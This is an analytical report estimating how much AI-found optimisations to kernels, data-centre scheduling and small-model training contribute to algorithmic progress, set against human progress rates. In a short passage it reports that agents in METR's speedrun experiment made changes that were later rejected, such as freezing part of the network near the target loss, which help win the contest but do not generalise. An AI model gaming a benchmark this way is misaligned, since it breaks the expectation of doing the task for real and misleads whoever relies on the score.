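FlashAttention is the closest human counterpart to a kernel found by an AI system. In both cases, the output stays the same, the gain depends on the chip, and engineers can measure it by timing the kernel. AI systems now work on FlashAttention itself. AlphaEvolve has sped up one FlashAttention kernel, and *AVO* (2026), which describes a search by AI agents for faster attention kernels, treats FlashAttention-4 as the state of the art. The original FlashAttention was a larger idea than a better choice of tile size, though Dao and colleagues built it from two established techniques, tiling and recomputation.

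Comparing such gains with the human record takes two separate ledgers:

- **The FLOP ledger** records how much a change reduces the arithmetic needed to reach a fixed loss. The transformer and compute-optimal scaling belong here, and so does Ho and colleagues' 22,000×.
- **The time or cost ledger** records how much a change reduces the chip time or money needed for the same training run on the same hardware. FlashAttention's 1.15× to 1.7× belongs here, as does the 1 percent that AlphaEvolve's kernel saved in training Gemini.

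Some changes affect both the amount of arithmetic and how fast the hardware does it. For example, a mixture-of-experts model needs fewer FLOP to reach a given loss, but loses some of the time this saves because its chips have to exchange tokens.

The human total in the time ledger is far smaller. Byrnes guesses that it is about 2.5× since 2019 for models like GPT-2. On a log scale, the Gemini kernel's 1 percent is about 1.1 percent of that 2.5×, compared with 0.1 percent of the 22,000×. The 1.1 percent share is fairer but probably too high, because the 2.5× leaves out most of the work of restoring efficiency each time the hardware changed.

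## The size of AI-found gains in kernels, compilers and data-centre scheduling

Google has reported two AI-found gains with a known effect on a whole system: a rule for assigning jobs to machines and a faster kernel for training Gemini. At a halving time of 8 months, the two together equal about six days of algorithmic progress, or 1.6 percent of a year's progress. AI systems have also made much larger improvements, but most of these speed up a single operation, make finished models more efficient to run, or apply only to one company's specialised model.

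### How AlphaEvolve searches for better code

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that found both gains, repeatedly has language models edit a program and builds on the versions that score best. At each step, it picks one program from its database to improve and several others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. Two Gemini models, a fast one for quantity and a stronger one for quality, then propose edits. AlphaEvolve tests each edited program on easy cases first and runs only the promising ones on harder cases. The database keeps varied programs as well as the current best so that the search doesn't narrow to one idea too early.

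Novikov and colleagues tested the parts of this design by removing them one at a time on mathematical problems. Results got worse when every proposal started from the same initial program, when the prompt left out background on the problem, and when a single small language model wrote all the edits. The last result suggests that better models improve the search. AlphaEvolve's 2025 results may therefore understate what the same search would find today, because they came from Gemini 2.0, which newer models have since surpassed.

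### The scheduling rule

Google's scheduler, Borg, has to choose a machine for every incoming job. AlphaEvolve rewrote the function that ranks the machines with enough room. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The evolved function is

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The other two are smallest when c equals m, so they favour machines whose free processors and free memory are in the same proportion as the job's needs.

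Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 10 cores and 40 gigabytes free scores −2.4, and one with 4 cores and 80 gigabytes free scores −5.8. Putting the job on the second machine would leave 72 gigabytes of memory with only 2 cores to use it, and much of that memory might go unused.

Novikov and colleagues evolved the rule on a simulator of Google's data centres and checked it on recent workloads that the search had not seen. In simulation, the rule recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources, and measurements after deployment confirmed this. When they announced the result in May 2025, they reported that the rule had been in production for more than a year. They preferred it to a rule from deep reinforcement learning, which performed worse and would have been much harder for engineers to read and debug.

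The rule accounts for only processors and memory, whereas Gemini trains on specialised AI chips called TPUs. Novikov and colleagues don't break the 0.7 percent down by type of machine or job. Counting it as a 0.7 percent saving in training therefore assumes that training benefits as much as everything else Google runs, which probably overstates the saving.

### Kernels, compiled code and circuits

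The Gemini kernel is a cleaner case because it cut Gemini's own training time by 1 percent. The kernel ran 23 percent faster on average than it did with a tiling rule written by Google's experts, so the gain didn't come from fixing neglected code. The search took days. Novikov and colleagues estimate in their paper that engineers would have needed several months to do the same work, though they mention only weeks in their announcement.

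AlphaEvolve's speedup of a FlashAttention kernel was larger, at up to 32.5 percent. The system edited the intermediate code that Google's compiler produces, which engineers normally leave alone because the compiler has already optimised it heavily. It also made the steps before and after the kernel 15 percent faster. But the kernel was part of a trained model running on GPUs, and Novikov and colleagues don't report how much faster the whole model ran. If attention took up a fifth of the running time, a 32.5 percent speedup would make the model about 5 percent faster.

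A fourth change simplified a circuit in Google's next TPU by removing unnecessary bits. The tools that turn a circuit description into a chip layout independently made the same simplification, so AlphaEvolve seems to have added little beyond finding it earlier. In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues report that Google now uses AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design and has built another of AlphaEvolve's circuits into the next generation, but they give no figure for the gain.

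OpenAI's models have also worked on chips. Leiphone's *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, a Chinese technology press report, describes a project with AMD that completed about a year's engineering in under five months. But a better chip is a hardware gain, and counting it as algorithmic progress would repeat the double counting that Byrnes warns about.

### AlphaEvolve's results since 2025

The other results in the May 2026 update are more varied. AlphaEvolve improved how Google's Spanner database merges stored data, which cut the amount written to storage for each request by 20 percent. Its suggestions for compilers reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9 percent. It also found better rules for what to keep in a cache, in two days instead of months. These savings are useful, but none of them is in model training.

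Two outside companies did report faster training. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers and improved the model's quality. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, got a roughly fourfold speedup in both training and running models that predict the forces between atoms.

The usual formula equates Klarna's gain with 8 months of progress and Schrödinger's with 16, but these figures would mislead because they depend on how good the original code was. In 2022, switching from Hugging Face's library to Nvidia's Megatron-LM also doubled the training speed of a small GPT-2, without any new idea. Novikov and colleagues don't describe the companies' original code, so it is unclear how much of either gain a good engineer could have got from existing tools.

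### KernelEvolve at Meta

Meta's KernelEvolve automates kernel writing for the models that choose which advertisements people see. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper by the Meta team that built it, describes a search over a tree of programs. Each program's score is

score = running time of the PyTorch version / running time of the new kernel

and any kernel that gives wrong results scores zero. Language models write the candidates, while other software measures what slows each one down and feeds this into the next prompt. The prompt can also include manuals for the chip. This matters for Meta's own MTIA chips, because Meta doesn't publish the material that a public model would need to learn to program them.

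The resulting kernels were 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch versions. These ratios have the same weakness as Klarna's doubling. For example, KernelEvolve made a plain version of the attention step in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B 4.6 times as fast. FlashAttention was already 5.7 times as fast as standard attention in 2022, though on different hardware, so much of KernelEvolve's speedup could come from rediscovering known techniques.

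The results for complete models are more informative. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), an engineering post about the same system, reports that one advertising model handled over 60 percent more requests on Nvidia chips than a version that already used highly optimised kernels. A second advertising model trained with over 25 percent higher throughput on MTIA chips. A 1.25× gain in throughput equals 78 days of progress, more than twenty times the Gemini saving.

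It isn't more than twenty times as important, though, because Meta often has more than 1,500 ranking models in use and the post gives the training gain for just one of them. MTIA probably also had more room for improvement, since it has fewer ready-made kernels than Nvidia's chips.

Some of KernelEvolve's value comes from writing kernels that a chip lacks. Meta's models prepare their input with more than 200 kinds of operation, such as sorting ages into bands. If an AI chip lacks a kernel for just one of them, Meta may have to run the preparation on separate machines. For one model, this raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds. A merely adequate kernel for the missing operation avoids the need for separate machines, but its speedup can't be measured because there is no older kernel to compare it with.

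### Cheaper running at OpenAI

OpenAI has published larger gains than Google's, all in running finished models. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) that its coding agent, Codex, analysed weeks of traffic and wrote new rules for dividing requests among the cores of each chip. The new rules replaced a method that split requests into a fixed number of pieces, and increased text generation speed by over 20 percent.

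Three months later, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) described two more gains. The GPT‑5.6 Sol model rewrote the company's production kernels, which cut the cost of serving users by 20 percent. It also ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, a small model that predicts several tokens ahead for the large one to check together. This made text generation over 15 percent more efficient.

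The closest yardstick for these gains is Roodman's estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls 13-fold a year; a yardstick for training would be the wrong one. At that rate, a 20 percent cut in cost, which is a gain of 1.25×, takes about a month. The faster text generation is equivalent to about 26 days of progress, and the better draft model to about 20 days.

If all three gains multiplied in full, they would make up about a fifth of a year's fall in running costs. The real share is probably lower, because the draft model and the traffic rules affect only text generation, which is part of the total cost, and the gains may overlap. Even so, AI-found gains already seem to be a noticeable part of progress in running costs, unlike the published gains in training. Faster generation could also make reinforcement learning cheaper, because models generate the attempts they learn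 from, but OpenAI gives no figure for this.

### Converting the gains

Only Google's two gains are measured against a total broad enough to allow comparison with the historical trend in training efficiency. The table converts each gain into days of progress, using three different halving times.

| | Halvings of compute | Days at 5 months | Days at 8 months | Days at 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
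| Gemini kernel, 1 percent less training time | log₂(1/0.99) = 0.0145 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Scheduling rule, 0.7 percent of resources | log₂(1/0.993) = 0.0101 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Both together | 0.0246 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| Share of a year's progress | | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

The share is largest at the slowest rate of progress because a fixed gain then makes up more of the field's yearly progress.

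The remaining gains don't belong in this sum, for different reasons.

| AI-found gain | Why it is left out |
|---|---|
| FlashAttention kernel, up to 32.5 percent faster | No figure for the whole model, which was not in training |
| TPU circuits | A hardware gain of unknown size |
| Cache rules | Google reports only the engineering time saved |
| Spanner, 20 percent less data written | A saving in storage |
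| Compiler changes, nearly 9 percent smaller software | A saving in storage |
| Klarna, training twice as fast | One company's model, with unknown starting code |
| Schrödinger, roughly four times as fast | Models of atoms, with unknown starting code |
| KernelEvolve, 25 percent higher training throughput | One advertising model on one type of chip |
| KernelEvolve, 60 percent higher throughput in use | A saving in running a finished model |
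| OpenAI's gains of 15 to 20 percent | Savings in running finished models |

Test results can't be converted either. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Claude achieved a 52-fold speedup on one of Anthropic's coding tests, where skilled humans managed 4-fold. That is strong evidence of ability, but the size of a speedup on a test depends on how slow the test's designers made the original program.

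AlphaEvolve also made a theoretical discovery, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method mathematicians had used since 1969. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that this has much practical value. He points out that the new method uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of those takes three ordinary multiplications, so the true count for matrices of ordinary numbers could be anywhere from 50 to 144. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes AI-generated algorithms from OpenAI that reduce the number of steps in the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing. OpenAI has not reported a saving in training from them.

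### Why 1.6 percent may be too high

The six days are a one-off gain, not a yearly rate. Google was using the scheduling rule by May 2024, and the May 2026 update contains no new figure for Gemini's training. Averaged over those two years, the published gains come to about 0.8 percent of each year's progress, or about 0.5 percent without the scheduling rule, which may hardly affect training.

Both gains reduce the time a computation takes, whereas the 8-month halving time measures the fall in the FLOP needed to reach a given level of performance. The 1.6 percent figure is therefore a comparison with a kind of progress that these gains don't contribute to.

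The gains also leave out the resources used to find them. Davis finds Google's production results impressive but thinks Google has published too little to judge them. He asks how much human time and computing power the results took, and how many attempts failed.

The search is unlikely to use more computing than it saves. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of proposals, and Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on testing each one. At that rate, testing 5,000 proposals would take 500,000 hours. Saving 1 percent on a training run as large as Grok 4's would free about 3.5 million hours on H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation, so even a search that large would save more computing in one run than it used. Timing a kernel takes seconds, so the real search probably used far less. The human time is harder to dismiss, because someone had to choose the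 problem, build the simulator and write the scoring function.

### Why it may be too low

The gains look more important when compared with other savings in running time. Byrnes's guess of a 2.5× gain from faster execution over seven years is about 14 percent a year. At that rate, Google's two gains equal about 13 percent of one year's progress, and the Gemini kernel alone nearly 8 percent. The guess leaves out most work on new chips, so these shares are probably too high, but AI's contribution to this narrower kind of progress no longer seems negligible.

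Companies also have reasons not to publish everything they find. For AI to supply a tenth of a year's progress at the 8-month rate, a developer would need about ten separate 1 percent gains a year, with no overlap. A large company could plausibly have several that it keeps from competitors. But Google sells access to AlphaEvolve and would benefit from advertising a better result. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), which introduced the system to customers seven months after its announcement, repeated the original figures of 0.7, 23 and 1 percent. This repetition is weak evidence against much larger gains in Gemini's training up to then.

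New chips regularly allow further gains. *KernelEvolve* puts the hardware cycle at 12 to 18 months and estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise one kernel for one platform. Meta plans four generations of MTIA in two years. If AI search cut training time by another 1 percent on each new generation of chips, every 12 to 18 months, the yearly gain would equal 0.6 to 1 percent of a year's progress at the 8-month rate. Part of that gain would only restore efficiency that the old code had lost on the new chip.

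The engineering time AI saves may matter more than the size of the final gain. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports that Anthropic's model took about three days to write almost all the kernels needed to process prompts for one model on a new AMD chip, compared with up to 12 months before. Such delays waste computing capacity. Together AI's 4-bit kernel became 1.5 times as fast when it was retuned for Nvidia's Vera Rubin, so until then it had done only two-thirds of the work it could have done. Faster engineering reduces that loss by delivering the same kernel months earlier, but the kernel's final speed doesn't reflect this benefit.

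Human improvements to well-tuned code are usually small too. Stashuk, Yu and Shah improved on FlashAttention-4 by an average of 7.3 percent, less than AlphaEvolve's 23 percent gain over the tiling rule of Google's experts, though the two starting points may not have been equally good. Google's two gains combined are a little over a third the size of an average record improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, but they apply to some of the world's largest computing systems. They are good results by the standard of a single engineering project. Such gains make up a small share of progress mainly because so few have been published.

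## The size of AI-found improvements to model training methods

The size of the improvements AI agents find in training small language models depends largely on how well people have already tuned the code. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where people have competed since 2024, an agent's contribution typically cuts training time by 1 to 3 percent. On less heavily tuned programs, agents have found gains of roughly 10 to 30 percent. Some of these changes reduce the arithmetic a model needs, so they count as the same kind of algorithmic progress as the transformer. But they come from training runs millions of times smaller than the largest ones, and gains often change with scale.

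### Automated search before language-model agents

Researchers were using automated search to improve neural networks well before language models could write code. An early success was an activation function, a simple formula that a network applies to its internal signals between matrix multiplications. The usual choice at the time, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017), Ramachandran, Zoph and Le had a program build candidates from basic mathematical functions and test them in small image classifiers. The best one was Swish:

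Swish(x) = x / (1 + e^(−βx))

Replacing ReLU with Swish raised the accuracy of two larger image classifiers by 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points. But Hendrycks and Gimpel had already proposed the same function in 2016, with β fixed at 1. The search rediscovered it and made it better known.

Swish is part of SwiGLU, which Shazeer introduced in 2020 and which Meta's Llama models use. SwiGLU multiplies the output of Swish by a second set of signals, a technique called gating that people had developed separately. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.17× from SwiGLU, or 55 days of progress, so the historical total already includes a function that a machine found. That function probably accounts for much less than 55 days, because Shazeer found that gating worked about as well with GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel had designed by hand.

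*Primer* (So, Mańke et al., 2021) used an evolutionary search to modify the transformer. Most of the improvement came from two changes: squaring the output of ReLU, and blending each query, key and value with those of the tokens just before it. The paper reported that a 500-million-parameter model needed a quarter of the training compute, and that the advantage grew with scale. A lasting fourfold gain would equal 16 months of algorithmic progress.

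Developers did not widely adopt the whole design, but squared ReLU remains in use. Nvidia used it in Nemotron-4, a 340-billion-parameter model from 2024, and the NanoGPT speedrun has used it since the fifth record. A comment in the speedrun's code credits *Primer* and describes squared ReLU as about 1 to 2 percent better than GELU.

The optimizer Lion had a similar history. Chen, Liang and colleagues found it by evolving short programs, and reported in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) that it cut the compute for training some image models by up to a factor of five. For language models, they reported only that it matched or beat Adam, the standard optimizer. In *No Train No Gain* (2023), Kaddour, Key and colleagues then trained two language models, BERT and T5, on fixed compute budgets. Lion's advantage disappeared when they compared it with a standard optimizer whose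 learning rate fell to zero by the end of the run.

The gains first reported for both Primer and Lion were much larger than those language model developers later got. Gundlach and colleagues found the same tendency in papers about human inventions, so it isn't unique to machine search.

### AI's share of the NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun is less prone to this problem, because humans and agents have to beat the same record. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024), contestants can't change the training text, and anyone who changes the learning method must submit enough runs to show, at the 1 percent significance level, that the average loss meets the target of 3.28.

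METR analysed 77 records from 36 contributors. Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a human, and all four agents were specialised research systems, not general coding assistants. The table shows what they changed. The Hiverge gain comes from the official record times, and the other two gains come from *Aster* (Bicker, 2026).

| Record | AI system | Main changes | Gain | Time at the historical pace |
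|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Dividing work among chips; connections that skip layers | 1.012× | 4.1 days |
| 60 | Locus | A combined kernel for computing the loss | 1.009× | 3.2 days |
| 69 | Aster | Memory access in kernels | 1.017× | 5.9 days |
| 72 | Station | A higher minimum learning rate; shorter texts early in training | Unknown | Unknown |

The first three gains multiply to 1.038×, while the whole speedrun went from 45 minutes to 1.43, or 31.5×. Their log share is therefore

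ln(1.038) / ln(31.5) = 0.037 / 3.45 = 1.1%

If Station's gain equalled the average for records since agents joined, about 1.3 percent, the share of all four would be 1.5 percent.

That figure understates how agents compare with their current human competitors, because humans had made most of the progress before any agent took part. The time fell from 2.656 minutes just before Hiverge's record in September 2025 to 1.43 minutes, a gain of 1.86×. The three known AI gains account for 6 percent of that on a logarithmic scale, or about 8 percent with Station's record included and assumed to be of average size. Agents share the credit for 4 of the 46 records in that period, or 9 percent, so their gains per record were about as large as everyone else's.

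*First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a June 2026 post from Recursive, a company that builds automated research systems, reports that agents cut the speedrun time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. This 1.028× gain equals about 10 days of progress and is larger than any of the three earlier gains of known size. It raises AI's log share to about 2 percent of the speedrun's total progress and 11 percent of the progress since September 2025. These shares could be too low if agents also contributed to other records after March.

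### How to interpret the AI records

METR rated how original each record was, from shallow to breakthrough. None of the four AI records reached the top two levels, and all their ideas were imported or adapted from earlier work. But METR found them similar to a random sample of recent human records, so these four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Station also found that the compiled code was silently ignoring one of the settings, which people had missed for months.

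It is unclear how much credit the agents deserve. Each record has a human co-author, and METR doesn't know how closely the humans directed the work, how many attempts failed or how much computing the successful ones used. The agents may also have learned relevant ideas from their training data, and human contestants may have used AI assistants without crediting them. Records came much faster after September 2025, with 46 in six months compared with 12 in the previous eight, but the credits don't show whether AI help was one of the reasons.

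Many of the AI-found changes also count as savings in time, including the kernels that Locus and Aster rewrote. Hiverge combined hardware-side changes with a change to the network, and the record gives only their joint effect. Station's two changes to how the model learns are the clearest case of savings in FLOPs, but theirs is the only size missing from the record.

### What agents find when they work alone

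An experiment by METR (2026) avoids several of these problems. METR gave six models the code of record 78 (85.56 seconds) and let each work alone for up to five days with 32 Nvidia H100 chips and a budget of $10,000. METR then reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times to separate real gains from lucky runs.

The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found no improvements distinguishable from noise. The best two made real improvements, of about 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1 percent for GPT-5.5. These gains are equivalent to 5 and 3.5 days of progress, respectively, or to one or two human contributions.

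The speedrun's maintainer then reviewed the changes and judged that only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's would be acceptable. The rejected changes included freezing part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, which saves time in the contest but would be of little use for training a different model. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but also praised a faster way of loading data GPT-5.5 had found by examining its training logs.

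To compare costs, METR interviewed two leading contestants, who estimated they had spent about 140 hours on six records worth 9.8 percent in total. METR settled on 16 human hours for each 1 percent, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. At that rate, Opus 4.8 achieved more than a human would have for the same money until it had spent about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 did so until about $2,300.

These thresholds depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a 1 percent improvement costs a human $1,000, the threshold for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the threshold rises to $14,400. METR thinks it probably underestimated the human effort, because its figure leaves out much of the time spent reading and thinking. METR also suspects that many of the agents' experiments, which made up 70 to 90 percent of most budgets, were wasteful. But cheaper experiments would probably not have made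 the final gains much larger, since progress had slowed well before the money ran out.

Record 78 included some work by earlier agents, which may have left fewer easy improvements for these agents to find. METR could not avoid this simply by starting from much older code, because when it tried record 12, it found that the models' training data contained later solutions.

### The optimizer contest

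A separate track of the speedrun counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants can change the optimizer, the initial parameter values and the settings, but not the network or the data. Faster kernels don't reduce the number of steps, so a gain here is close to a reduction in FLOP, apart from any extra arithmetic in the optimizer.

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes how two agents, Claude Code and Codex, worked on this track for two weeks in spring 2026. They did about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Claude Code cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a gain of 1.02×, or 7 days of progress.

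The agents built this record largely from methods that human contestants were publishing at the same time. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. By August, human contestants had cut the number of steps to 2,600, a further gain about six times as large as the agents' on a logarithmic scale.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published that August, tested whether agents could make such progress without seeing the human work. It covers 153 runs by 18 models, which had no internet access and started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reduced this to 2,726 steps in just under nine days, a gain of 1.21× compared with 1.27× for the human record. On a logarithmic scale, a single agent achieved 80 percent of the human progress from that baseline.

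Fable 5's gain would equal 66 days of progress if it were new. People had already gone further, so it does not advance the frontier, but it shows that agents have become much better at this kind of work. Intology, the company that built Locus, had earlier given agents 2.7 days to improve speedrun code. It found that they recovered less than 10 percent of five months of human progress, a result Prime Intellect cites. The two tests differ in length and in what the agents could change, so better models explain only part of the gap.

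GPT-5.5's results show how much access to human ideas can matter. Running in Codex, it got down to 2,950 steps in the spring, when it could read other contestants' work, but only to 3,234 in August, when it had no internet access. The August run lasted about a day, compared with two weeks for the spring run, which must account for some of the difference.

The models in the August test mostly tried similar ideas, but the better models experimented more carefully. They repeated borderline tests before rejecting an idea, and retried failed ideas when the rest of the program changed. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect is unsure whether this is because the models are limited or because the contest rewards small, quick improvements.

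### Karpathy's autoresearch

The best-known AI-found improvement to training code is the set of 20 changes that an agent made to Karpathy's nanochat. The system he used, autoresearch, gives an agent a file of code to edit, a score and a time limit for each experiment. According to *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days to find the 20 changes.

The agent worked on a small 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied its changes to a 24-layer one. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The 11 percent is therefore a cut in training time, equivalent to a 1.12× gain, or about 40 days of progress. If the gain held at the frontier, it would be more than six times as large as that from Google's kernel and scheduling rule combined.

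A second round cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65, a gain of 1.09×, or 31 days. Karpathy said on Hacker News that he had told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun. The agent made more tuning changes and some changes to the architecture, including one that lets each token take in information from the token before it. It adapted this decisive idea from a human contestant, who had introduced it to the speedrun the previous September.

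The first round is also hard to classify. Kahn reports that some critics saw autoresearch as a version of AutoML, the automated tuning that companies have used for years. Karpathy replied that older methods were far weaker because they couldn't write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments. The methods do differ, but an agent that can write any code can still mainly adjust existing settings. When a reader asked which improvements an ordinary tuning program could not have found, Karpathy gave examples from the second round. If most of the 20 changes in the first round were new values for settings that Karpathy had written, much of the 40 days is better credited to tuning than to discovery.

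Nanochat had also received far less attention than the speedrun, so large gains were easier to find. On a related benchmark for training a small model on a small compute budget, Recursive's system reached the previous best loss 1.3 times as fast. That equals three months of progress, while the same system's gain on the speedrun equals 10 days. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19 percent improvement after 37 experiments on one of his company's models, but this was a gain in performance, which cannot be converted into compute without a scaling curve.

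### Why a 52-fold speedup adds nothing to the total

The largest speedup comes from a test Anthropic gives to each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 52 times. A skilled human takes four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

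Converting the 52× speedup into years of algorithmic progress makes no sense, because no company was training its main models with the test's slow starting code, so making that code faster saves no compute at the frontier. The usual formula would give 3.8 years, or 40 percent, on a log scale, of everything researchers achieved from 2014 to 2023. Prime Intellect notes that the test runs on ordinary processors, not AI chips, so many of the fixes might not apply to a large training run. Anthropic itself warns against reading the 52× figure as a real-world training speedup.

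The score does measure skill at finding inefficiencies, since all the models and the human started from the same code. In the speedrun, where dozens of people had already removed most inefficiencies, METR's best agent gained 1.5 percent. METR did not test Mythos Preview, which might have done better, but no model could find another 52× gain by cleaning up code that is already close to efficient.

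### From small models to large ones

Even a real gain on a small model may not carry over to a large one. A speedrun trains a 124-million-parameter model on about 0.73 billion tokens, using roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND formula. The largest known training run used about a billion times as much compute.

The speedrun's history gives some idea of how well such gains transfer, at least to somewhat larger models. In January 2025, the small model trained 15 times as fast as the original baseline. When Jordan and colleagues scaled the same program to a model with 350 million parameters, that model trained 11.9 times as fast as the baseline for its size. On a logarithmic scale, 91 percent of the gain carried over.

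Less of the gain carried over when the increase in model size was larger. In October 2024, the program trained the small model about 3.5 times as fast as its baseline. Scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters that month, it matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. That 2.5× gain is a little over 70 percent of the small model's gain on a logarithmic scale. These percentages are rough because the baselines and measures differ, and both tests used models far smaller than frontier models. Jordan and colleagues agree that some of the speedrun's methods are unlikely to scale.

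The advantage of Muon, the optimizer that contestants invented in 2024, was smaller in larger models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues carefully tuned each optimizer they compared. The best ones, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as the standard AdamW in models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion. At the historical pace of algorithmic progress, speedups of those sizes would take about four months and one month, respectively.

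Two Chinese companies still found Muon useful enough to adopt in large models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. There appears to be no public example of a large model that uses a new architecture or optimizer invented by a language-model agent, though a company could be using one without saying so. The clearest examples of machine-found components in large models are still Swish and squared ReLU, which came from older kinds of search.

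Results in a related area also suggest caution. Anthropic asked a group of agents to work out how to train a strong model using only a weaker one as supervisor, which is an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, and the agents closed 97 percent. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to the models Anthropic uses in its products.

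Small tests can also miss an advantage that grows with scale. Suppose an agent invents an architecture that breaks even with existing methods at the size of the speedrun, but whose advantage grows with training compute C as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM, as C^0.28. If that trend continued to the largest known training run, the architecture would provide an efficiency gain of about 320×, or more than five years of progress. But the speedrun would show no gain, so the agent would probably discard the architecture.

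To notice such an idea, an agent would have to train models of several sizes and compare how quickly the loss falls. This takes far more compute than a single small run, and noise can easily hide small differences between the slopes. The rules of nanochat partly address this by accepting only changes that should work across models of different depths. Karpathy expects large companies to have swarms of agents tune small models and then test the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones. That would filter out changes that help less as models grow. It would find an architecture as important as the transformer only if that architecture already looked promising in the smallest models.

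## How much AI adds by speeding up human researchers

AI help may account for more than a third of Anthropic's current progress, based on figures in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That share is far larger than the 1.6 percent of a year's progress that Google's two AI-found gains add up to, but it is much less certain, because nobody can observe how fast the same researchers would have worked without AI.

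### Gains that neither ledger credits to AI

Suppose a researcher tests ten ideas a month for improving a training method. With AI agents writing and running the experiments, the same researcher tests a hundred. The sixtieth idea works and cuts the compute for a training run by 10 percent. Because the idea was the researcher's own, its 37 days of progress count as human progress. But the agents brought the gain forward by more than five months, since the researcher reached the sixtieth idea in 18 days instead of six months.

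An Anthropic researcher told METR that implementing a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never got done. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic staff now test many more ideas with AI help.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But people still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI gives no figure for the overall speedup and expects it to be smaller than these measures suggest. It also notes that its computing power had grown significantly, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

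### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free for the work.

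The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This figure is a ratio of two speeds, not a compute-equivalent gain, so the formula for days of progress doesn't apply.

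The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, 1.9 probably overstates the acceleration. A relatively slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025 would also make 1.9 too high.

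Unreleased models strengthen the case that the faster pace is real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress at the old rate before and after it. Anthropic's newer internal models continue the steeper trend, which makes a one-time jump less plausible. Including them also raises the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

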